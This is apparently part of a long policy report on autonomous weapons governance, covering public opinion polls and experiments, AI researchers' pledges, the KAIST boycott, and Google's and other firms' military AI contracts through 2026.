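The newest example came from the two strongest powers in November 2026, when President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva conference. According to Bot Mutiny, American diplomats told the conference that the two leaders had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but the diplomats remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary,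 said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned that agreement. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) noted that the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the agreement in their official summaries, so anyone could quote it back to them. The 2026 version is much broader but also much vaguer, since a soldier who launches a loitering munition and leaves it to find its own target is still "involved" in the attack.

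## What the public thinks of autonomous weapons

When Human Rights Watch called for a ban in 2012, it appealed to the Martens Clause, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience". On a broad reading, a weapon that shocks ordinary people may already be unlawful, and opinion polls become a kind of legal evidence. But lawyers disagree about what the clause means, and polls may not be able to measure public conscience. Millar and Moon (2015), in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, agree that the clause gives the public a say but criticise the design of many surveys.

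Public opinion could also matter without the law, because governments may fear their voters. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, cite experiments in which politicians changed their views on international questions after seeing polling data, and in which public resistance made military officers warier of recommending force. For either route to work, people must still dislike autonomous weapons after hearing the arguments in favour.

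### Polls from 2013 to 2021

In Charli Carpenter's 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, which also tested the "killer robots" label, 55 percent opposed autonomous weapons, 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were unsure (Duck of Minerva, 2013). Nearly 40 percent of the whole sample were strongly opposed, and opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right. On a separate question, 53 percent supported the new campaign to ban the weapons.

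Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Many who were unsure expressed worry, and one wrote that the idea "sounds like something I would oppose". Supporters most often said that the weapons would protect American troops. But soldiers, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more than other people did. Active-duty troops opposed them most, though a sample of 1,000 cannot have included many of them.

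The polling company Ipsos has since asked the question in many countries. The Campaign commissioned the polls of 2018 and 2020.

| Fieldwork | Countries | Opposed | In favour | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 23 | 56% | 24% | 19% |
| December 2018 | 26 | 61% | 22% | 17% |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 28 | 61% | 21% | 17% |

In 2018 Ipsos told respondents in 26 countries that the UN was reviewing autonomous weapons and that, unlike current drones, these would choose and attack targets without human intervention. It then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". According to Human Rights Watch, majorities in 20 of the countries were opposed, including 60 percent in China, 59 percent in Russia, 54 percent in Britain and 52 percent in the United States. India was the clearest exception. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across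 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* puts support there at 50 percent and opposition at 37 percent. Israelis split evenly, at 41 percent each.

Between the 2017 and 2018 polls, less than two years apart, opposition rose by 24 percentage points in China and 21 in Turkey, and fell by 10 in Russia. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, said public sentiment was "hardening". But Ipsos had slightly changed the question, and its online samples in several countries were richer and better connected than the general population. Swings this large also suggest that many respondents had no settled view.

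The reasons people gave for their opposition look more like a taboo. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that 66 percent of opponents in the 2020 poll said the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". Respondents could give more than one reason, and 53 percent said the weapons would be unaccountable, while 42 percent worried about technical failures. If these are people's real reasons, better technology should not change many minds.

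### American polls during the 2026 dispute

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Several organisations commissioned polls while the dispute was in the news.

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF reports that 79 percent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The share was 81 percent among both Democrats and Republicans.

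But 71 percent also backed American work on AI-controlled weapons, to learn about them and guard against rivals, even if the weapons never entered service. So at least roughly half of respondents accepted developing the weapons while wanting a human to decide on every use of lethal force. That position resembles the nuclear taboo, which restrains use but not possession, and falls well short of the Campaign's original demand for a ban on development. In a Gallup poll, 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries.

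Morning Consult polled another 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for safeguards on AI. Rocco (2026) reports in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that three-quarters agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. In the question-by-question results from Morning Consult (2026), 66 percent definitely or probably wanted the military to adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Because the question combined the two uses, it is unclear how many of the 66 percent were thinking mainly of surveillance.

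Voters no longer agreed across party lines when pollsters asked about the dispute itself. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March and found that 47 percent sided with Anthropic and 31 percent with the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth.

| | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
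| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |
| Military families | 44% | 35% |

Republicans' answers may have been consistent. The question described Anthropic's rules as limits to prevent misuse and did not mention autonomous weapons. A voter can also want a human to approve every strike and still think that the government, not a supplier, should make that rule. Several Trump voters commented that a company that takes the Pentagon's money should accept its terms. Even so, nearly everyone accepted the principle when party loyalty was not at stake, and many stopped defending it when that meant siding against their own party.

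### Does opposition survive a good argument?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that polls like Carpenter's measured first reactions. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016), he asked some Americans a question much like hers and gave others a scenario first, such as one in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Without a scenario, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was "too early" to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

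Horowitz said in a talk that people's moral qualms about autonomous weapons go away once they hear that adversaries are already developing and deploying them, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The same fear of rivals keeps governments from signing a treaty.

Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that people will like a weapon more if they are told to assume it is necessary and effective. She wrote that Horowitz had tested only considerations in the weapons' favour and had included no scenario in which the robots went haywire or slaughtered civilians. She compared his method to asking people about torture after telling them that a bomb is ticking and that torture works. Some will say yes, but conscience is supposed to hold people back in just such cases. Her own respondents' explanations fit this argument, since supporters mostly wanted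 to protect their own side's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

She added that 50 percent of Horowitz's respondents still opposed the weapons after reading the favourable scenarios. But she puts opposition without any scenario at 48 percent. The two figures probably come from different questions, so they do not show how far opposition fell.

Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already found that most people disliked the weapons, and he wanted to know how firm that dislike was. He also pointed out that polls with neutral questions count pacifists, who object to all weapons, as opponents of autonomy. He argued that because most people know little about the subject, politicians and activists will shape their views once it is widely debated.

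Carpenter is right that experiments of this kind cannot show what people ought to think, or what the Martens Clause requires. But Horowitz has the stronger argument about politics, because a government that wants these weapons will tell voters that they save soldiers' lives and that the enemy already has them, so the Campaign needs public opposition to them that can withstand those claims.

### Error rates against dignity

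*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023), by three researchers at Charles University in Prague, describes a June 2022 experiment with 999 Americans that addressed two of these objections. The researchers compared an autonomous weapon with an otherwise similar one under human control, which removes the problem of pacifists, and they varied the harm to civilians, which Horowitz had left out.

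Respondents read about a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can strike it with either of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program for the other. Either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents read different information about the risk of such mistakes, then said which drone the commander should use.

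When told nothing about the risk, only 7 percent of respondents chose the autonomous drone. The researchers report the other results as odds ratios, which convert to roughly the shares below.

| What respondents read about the risk of hitting civilians by mistake | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| The risk is the same for both drones | about 13% |
| The risk is somewhat higher with the human pilot | about 61% |
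| The risk is much higher with the human pilot | about 66% |

The small rise from 7 to 13 percent suggests that some people had assumed the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. When the researchers asked a separate group of 300 people to guess the risk of misidentification, the average estimate was 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one.

Even at equal risk, almost nine in ten people wanted a human to choose the target. But respondents had to pick one drone, so weak and strong preferences counted equally. The next row is a better measure of strength. A modest safety advantage for the machine won over about half of all respondents, so their preference for a human pilot must have been fairly weak.

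About a third still chose the human pilot when they read that he was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake. These people come closest to holding a taboo, but some of them may not have believed the figures, so a third is probably an upper limit on the share who hold one.

The experiment gave little support to the Campaign's other arguments. Another group read that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths, and this made no significant difference to their choice. The result does not prove that people are indifferent to accountability. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

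To test the argument from dignity, the researchers went back to 836 of the original respondents a month later. They asked whether even terrorists deserve to be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automatic execution machine in prisons would violate the prisoners' dignity. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many of them still chose it when the human pilot was more likely to hit civilians.

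In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a drone under human control and by one controlled by a computer program. Yet 41 percent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. One respondent in the main experiment wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands". So some people object to a machine making this decision, but few of them connect their objection with dignity.

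This complicates Rosert and Sauer's advice to argue first from dignity. If autonomous drones become more accurate than piloted ones and the public believes it, a campaign based on the mistakes of autonomous drones will indeed lose much of its support. But for now, the dignity argument persuades fewer people. The Prague researchers recommend using both arguments.

In *Mind over Metal* (2026), Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues repeated the approach in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, information about the risk of mistakes affected people similarly in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which is evidence against the suspicion that the Nigerian scenario had inflated support by using terrorists as targets. Chinese respondents were more favourable to autonomous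 weapons overall than the others, although in the 2018 Ipsos poll Chinese respondents had been more opposed than Americans.

### How a taboo would look

People who oppose a weapon because they expect it to kill the wrong people are making a judgment about risk, and they should change their minds if the risk falls. People who hold a taboo against the weapon would still oppose it. To tell the two apart, researchers can present the weapon as the less harmful option and see whether people still reject it.

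Allison and colleagues collected data that allow this test for other weapons. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, their approval of imaginary American strikes on a Chinese or Russian arms factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person saw twenty strikes, in pairs, with the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths varied at random. The ratings below are calculated from the study's regression estimates, for a strike on Russia with a 65 percent chance of success.

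| Weapon | Approval if it kills "some" people | Approval if it kills "a massive amount" of people |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Cluster munitions | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Chemical | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Biological | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Respondents rated a nuclear strike that killed some people lower than a conventional strike that killed a massive number. Chemical and biological strikes showed the same pattern by a narrower margin. When offered a nuclear strike that would probably succeed and a non-nuclear strike with more moderate odds of success, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time. Fear of retaliation does not explain the ranking well, since respondents thought a counterattack was about as likely after a conventional strike as after a chemical one.

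Most of the world's governments have banned cluster munitions, but Americans in the study treated them much like ordinary bombs and preferred a cluster strike with few deaths to a conventional strike with many. Fewer than a third strongly supported prohibiting them, while more than two-thirds strongly supported a ban on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and its adoption by other countries evidently did not create much of a taboo among Americans.

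Autonomous weapons were not on the list, so the comparison relies on two studies with different scenarios. But in the Prague experiment, a majority chose the autonomous drone once it was somewhat less likely to kill civilians by mistake. That looks far more like Americans' view of cluster munitions than their view of nuclear weapons. Most people seem to dislike autonomous weapons without considering them taboo.

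A taboo may not need strong support in polls, however. In an earlier experiment by Sagan and Valentino, which Allison and colleagues mention, most Americans would have backed a nuclear strike killing two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Governments have kept to the nuclear taboo anyway. Most Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945, before that taboo existed, so the public can turn against a weapon later. But the nuclear taboo grew while people were learning how much worse the bomb was than other weapons. Autonomous weapons may become more accurate, in which case familiarity would weaken the public's aversion to them.

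### How far the dislike spreads

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested whether unease about killer robots makes people suspicious of military AI in general, as campaigners might hope. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite pictures to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

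The fully autonomous system came last in all nine countries, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). Respondents were less negative than in the Ipsos polls of 2018 and 2020, in which most people were opposed. The wording probably explains part of the difference, because the new question described a defence system and asked whether it was "appropriate", while the older ones asked about use "in war". People's views may also have softened since 2020, but one survey with a different question cannot establish that.

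The researchers then asked what kind of person supports military AI. They measured moral opposition to autonomous weapons by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Across all six uses combined, this opposition was almost unrelated to support for military AI. The best predictor by far was whether people thought AI was good for society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force.

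Moral opposition had a clear but modest effect for the fully autonomous system alone. The standardised effect was −0.17, compared with −0.02 for the six uses together. A favourable view of AI had an effect about four times as large in the other direction for that system. People apply the moral objection narrowly, and object much less to software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

People who saw AI as more dangerous were also slightly more supportive of military AI, which the researchers had not expected. One explanation they offer is that people who think AI is powerful expect other countries to build it and do not want their own to go without it. The survey cannot confirm this, but it fits what Horowitz said about rivals. Warnings that a technology is dangerous may persuade some people that their own army needs it.

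### Has opinion moved any government?

Judging by what governments did in November 2026, there is little sign that the countries with the most public opposition to autonomous weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll are the keenest on a treaty. This suggests that governments are not following their voters on this question.

| Country | Public opposed, December 2018 | Government's position, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
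| Türkiye | 78% | Resisted binding rules |
| South Korea | 74% | Resisted binding rules |
| Mexico | 64% | Proposed negotiating a treaty within a year |
| Belgium | 63% | Proposed negotiating a treaty within a year |
| Russia | 59% | Refused any negotiation |
| Britain | 54% | Resisted binding rules |
| United States | 52% | Resisted binding rules |
| Brazil | 46% | Proposed negotiating a treaty within a year |
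| Israel | 41% | Resisted binding rules |

The two countries whose publics most opposed autonomous weapons both resisted the treaty, while Brazil, whose public was less opposed than the American public, was among its leading sponsors. A month before the 2018 poll, South Korea had already joined Russia, Israel and the United States in rejecting negotiations, and Brazil had formally proposed them, so the eight-year gap does not explain the mismatch. Whether a country makes such weapons or expects to need them predicts its government's position better than its polls do.

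The most likely reason is that hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on this issue. Horowitz noted that autonomous weapons are not a hot-button subject for the American public. A government can safely ignore opinions that people form only when a pollster asks. The experiments on politicians suggest that public opinion can influence officials who pay attention to it, but no government is known to have changed its position on autonomous weapons because of its voters.

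The 2026 dispute gave Americans a rare chance to react to a real decision. In the February survey, 50 percent called penalising Anthropic government overreach that would set a dangerous precedent, while 35 percent thought it necessary for national security. By early March the Pentagon had formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, against the larger share of public opinion but with most Republican voters on its side.

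## Pledges by AI researchers and technology companies

Voters have had little influence on autonomous weapons, but armies need the skills of the engineers who could build them. Since 2015 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind *Slaughterbots*, has worked with Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, to turn those engineers against the weapons. They collected signatures for two open letters and a pledge. Only the pledge, from 2018, committed the signatories themselves to refuse anything.

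### Two letters and a pledge

Walsh and the institute released the first letter on 28 July 2015 at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so they would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories also had a professional interest in a ban. They wrote that just as most chemists don't want to build chemical weapons, most AI researchers don't want to build AI weapons, and don't want others to tarnish their field by doing so and provoke a public backlash against it.

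The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) now has 34,378 signatures. An earlier copy kept by Stop Killer Robots (2015) records signatures from 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people. The signatories include Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The letter did not commit them to turn down work on autonomous weapons.

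In August 2017 Walsh gathered 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, again including Musk and Hassabis. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they told the governments in the CCW that they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their technology into weapons. A press release from Walsh's university presented the letter as a call for a ban, but the founders only implored governments to find a way to protect everyone from the danger. They offered technical advice and made no commitment about what their own companies would sell.

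The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* followed in July 2018. Its signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. They said they would hold themselves to this standard because strong laws did not yet exist. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reports that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch. The total is now 5,218. DeepMind signed as an organisation, but its parent company, Google, is not among the signatories named in the announcement.

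The organisers wanted the pledge to create stigma. Its text calls for "stigmatizing" an arms race, and Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called weapons that decide by themselves to kill people "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons". But they left the key word, "support", undefined. An engineer who refuses to work on a drone's targeting software is clearly keeping the promise, but it is much less clear what the promise requires of someone who improves a general-purpose model that an army later buys, or whose employer signs a military contract over their objections. The announcement did exclude drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons from the pledge. It mentioned no way to check whether signatories kept their word and no consequence for breaking it.

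### The boycott of a Korean university

In February 2018 KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, opened a research centre on defence and AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The two announced that they were joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms. The Korea Times (2018) reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part, and wrote that AI arms "would search for and eliminate targets without human control". The newspaper was describing AI arms in general, but the boycott's organisers later quoted the phrase as if it described the centre's own projects.

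On 4 April more than 50 researchers from 30 countries declared a boycott of KAIST (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). They would not visit the university, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied that KAIST had no intention of developing "killer robots". He then extended the promise to all of the university's research, and within a week the researchers called off the boycott.

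This was a quick success, but KAIST gave up very little. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reports that the university refused to end its work with Hanwha or its defence research. The centre's four main tasks were a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a pilot training system and object-tracking software. None of these is an autonomous weapon by itself, but the submarine navigation and tracking software would be useful parts of one. Walsh had not asked KAIST to stop all military work. He told Times Higher Education (*Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*, 2018) that AI had legitimate military uses, such as clearing mines.

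KAIST and the Hanwha group have since expanded their cooperation. Hanwha Systems and KAIST had a three-year agreement on AI research from August 2020 (Lee, *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration*). In 2023 KAIST opened another centre with a sister company, Hanwha Aerospace, to develop self-driving military vehicles that can find their position when an enemy jams their signals (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*). In July 2025 KAIST joined a Hanwha Systems agreement on air-defence AI that is meant to help commanders choose weapons (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*).

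All of this is compatible with Shin's promise, because a vehicle can find its own route without choosing its own targets, and a commander who takes advice from software still makes the decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether KAIST abandoned any project because of the boycott or whether it had never planned an autonomous weapon.

The boycott produced some stigma. Park noticed that KAIST had removed the news of the centre's opening from its website and begun to call Hanwha Systems an "IT firm". That fits the second sign, in which actors hide or excuse a practice, although KAIST gave no reason for the removal. The threatened loss of contact with leading scientists was also a penalty, which is the third sign.

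Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018). But the threat probably worked because it covered the whole university, which gave the president a reason to answer for the laboratory. Universities depend on visits, joint papers and the good opinion of other scientists. Hanwha, which sells to armies, depends on these much less, and the boycott did not apply to it.

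### Google and Project Maven

Google was a harder test because it risked losing a large customer, the Pentagon. It was working on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones to help find targets. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it also published principles ruling out certain uses of its AI.

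One exclusion in Google's *AI Principles* covered weapons and other technology designed or used mainly to injure people or directly help injure them. Google could have argued that Maven was acceptable under that wording, since software that labels objects in a video does not injure anyone directly. The company also reserved the right to change its list of exclusions. Still, Google had given up a valuable customer because its employees found the work shameful, which is the fourth sign of stigma. It stayed wary of defence work for years.

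The Pentagon lost much less than Google did, because Maven continued after Google's employees stopped their company from taking part. Palantir, a data company that welcomes military work, took over the project, according to Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak*.

Google removed the exclusion of weapons from its principles on 4 February 2025. Hassabis, who had personally signed both letters and the pledge, and another Google executive, James Manyika, defended the new principles in a blog post. According to Fortune (2025), they wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security. They also referred to a "global competition" for leadership in AI, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

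In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The contract states that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say that nothing obliges the Pentagon to respect this limit. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the institute LawAI, said that Google must remove any safeguards in the models that block something lawful the government wants to do.

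The protest this time was smaller. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* reports that more than 600 employees, including directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter against classified military work the day before the news broke. The number later rose to around a thousand. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's British staff also began trying to form the first union at a leading AI laboratory. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military, and kept the contract.

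Several people resigned over the following months. A Google director left in June (Collins (2026), *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind to make power grids more efficient, resigned over the company's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle (2026), *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were about to leave, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

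Whether DeepMind broke its pledge depends on what "support" means. In the company's favour, a DeepMind researcher who opposes the contract told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone. Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, so it still treats some weapons work as different from selling a general-purpose model. But DeepMind promised not to support the use of autonomous weapons. Supplying its models to a military that wants such weapons, under a contract that gives Google no veto, is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise. Because the networks are classified, outsiders could not tell if the Pentagon used Gemini to develop an autonomous weapon.

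### What the best-known signatories did next

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the most detailed account of how signatories behaved under pressure. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who tried to stop the contract and then resigned, did not expect Google to care if 100 ordinary engineers left. He thought about ten people who were very hard to replace might be enough, or perhaps only one, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a signatory of the pledge.

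Turner collected about 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition to Dean and met him for lunch. Dean took a public risk by signing a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused similar terms. Turner wanted him to threaten to leave if Google signed the contract, and argues in Transformer that the pledge required him to. As far as Turner knows, Dean made no such threat. He left Google that August, after the contract was in force, and has not publicly linked his departure to it.

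| Signatory | Signed | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | 2015, 2017, 2018 | Defended the removal of Google's weapons exclusion; runs the laboratory that builds Gemini |
| Elon Musk | 2015, 2017, 2018 | His company xAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms |
| Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind | 2017, 2018 | Now runs AI at Microsoft, which accepted similar terms |
| Jeff Dean | 2018 | Backed Anthropic in court; stayed when Google signed; left in August 2026 |
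| Stuart Russell | 2015, 2017, 2018 | Called the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic an "extortion racket" at a conference, but issued no statement |

Musk's reversal is the plainest. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that SpaceX and xAI were competing in the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, from which Google withdrew. A person could in principle remain in charge of each strike by a swarm, so entering the contest does not prove that Musk broke his promise. But it is closer to weapons work than anything Google is known to have done. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

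Russell did not break the pledge, which forbids helping with the weapons but does not oblige anyone to campaign against a contract. Turner had hoped for more from him. At a conference in Paris in February 2026, Russell agreed to seek a public statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he helped to found. Its interim director promised a poll of members, who were nearly unanimous in a show of hands, but the poll never took place. This is Turner's account, and the association may have had good reasons. Even so, it had everything it needed to make a statement, and doing so would have been a much smaller sacrifice than an engineer makes by resigning.

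### What researchers think and when they have leverage

Researchers' reluctance about weapons is narrower than the pledge might suggest. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed having AI researchers work on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military work, particularly logistics software. Most of the researchers contacted did not reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so.

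That difference helps to explain the weaker protest at Google in 2026. In 2018 employees were objecting to one identifiable project that helped to find targets. A contract for a general-purpose model covers logistics, translation and office work as well as anything that might help with a weapon, so employees who would refuse to write targeting code can reasonably disagree about whether to oppose the whole contract.

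Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, analysed the early protests in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He treated AI researchers partly as a community of experts with shared values and partly as workers bargaining with employers. He attributed their successes to a coherent culture and high demand for scarce talent. Employers have more reason to listen to engineers who agree with one another and can easily find other jobs. He considered both advantages crucial to future activism but thought its prospects were uncertain.

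Most employees' influence and ability to organise have since weakened. A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced workers' influence, and that companies hope AI will replace some engineers. She also said that staff find it harder to organise because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Some employees did not know about the letter against the Pentagon contract. In 2024, Google fired 50 people who protested against a contract with the Israeli government, according to Obsolete.

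The government has also made refusal riskier for employers. In 2018 Google could leave Maven without government punishment. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for its refusal, so other companies knew they could lose far more than one contract by refusing. They could also point out that most of their competitors had accepted. Engineers who wanted to leave in protest had fewer leading laboratories to go to, because more of them had signed.

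A few star researchers may have more leverage than ever because companies compete fiercely for them. This supports Turner's plan to concentrate on ten people, but it also makes protest depend on those with the most to lose. They hold senior posts, are often friends with the executives they would have to threaten, and can tell themselves that they do more good by staying. Obsolete argues that workers' power is near its peak because AI will make even scarce skills easier to replace. If so, researchers who save their influence for a more important fight may have less of it by then.

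### Why individuals can keep a promise while the field does not

A pledge not to work on autonomous weapons can fail to stop their development even if nobody breaks it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 engineers could build the software for an autonomous drone and 900 of them refuse. A project that needs 50 people can still hire from the remaining 100. It might have to offer each of them an extra $100,000 a year, which would add $5 million to its annual costs. That is a lot for a start-up but not for a major weapons programme. The refusals would stop the project only if it needed more than 100 people or a skill that only the 900 had.

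This is roughly what happened with Maven, when Google's engineers refused and Palantir did the work. Refusal may also change who works on military projects. If the most scrupulous engineers stay away, those who remain may be less inclined to object to a dangerous design. Campaigners would answer that someone who joins a project to restrain it usually ends up helping it, and that a norm cannot form if everybody with doubts takes the job anyway.

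Secrecy makes it hard for even an honest company to know whether it is keeping its promise. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff could not see or verify how the Pentagon would use their systems. The pledge does not require companies to publish their military contracts or let an outside body review them.

Signatories also face few consequences for changing course. The researchers who boycotted KAIST do not appear to have organised anything similar against Google DeepMind or xAI, probably because these companies employ many of the researchers' former students and provide computing power that universities cannot afford. A boycott of Google would demand a much greater sacrifice from many AI researchers than the KAIST boycott did from people who rarely visited Korea.

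A company can also change hands, and its new owner may never have promised anything. DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a commitment against military use when they sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, and DeepMind signed the pledge four years later. Neither promise prevented Google from selling its models to the Pentagon. Clearpath Robotics, the Canadian firm that first formally called for a ban, has belonged to the American company Rockwell Automation since 2023. Nothing suggests that Rockwell has used Clearpath to build weapons, but the founders who signed can no longer guarantee that it won't.

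### Do pledges raise the cost of building the weapons?

Defenders of pledges can accept most of this and still argue that pledges are worthwhile. A pledge makes recruitment harder, so projects cost more and take longer, and diplomats gain time to negotiate. It also lets uneasy engineers see that they are not alone, which makes the next protest easier to organise.

Google's history supports the argument about delay, at least for one company. Almost eight years passed between its promise to leave Maven and its classified contract for Gemini. But the staff revolt deserves most of the credit. Google wrote its exclusion of weapons in June 2018, before the pledge was launched, and never signed the pledge itself. The Pentagon also had other suppliers throughout, so Google's delay did not necessarily delay autonomous weapons. Diplomats did not use any time gained to agree on a treaty.

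The KAIST case offers little support, since the university's cooperation with Hanwha continued with almost no interruption. No publicly available data show how the boycott or the pledge affected recruitment at KAIST or at any arms company. Higher salaries would not prove much, because pay for AI engineers has risen everywhere.

The best recent evidence for the argument comes from OpenAI, which does not appear among the prominent signatories of the pledge. Nolan reports that its agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 led to staff dissent, a boycott by some customers and at least one senior resignation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The protest may also have improved the contract's terms. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to give some guarantee against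 certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only a small part of the text. The Pentagon kept both companies as suppliers.

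## Anthropic's refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons in 2026

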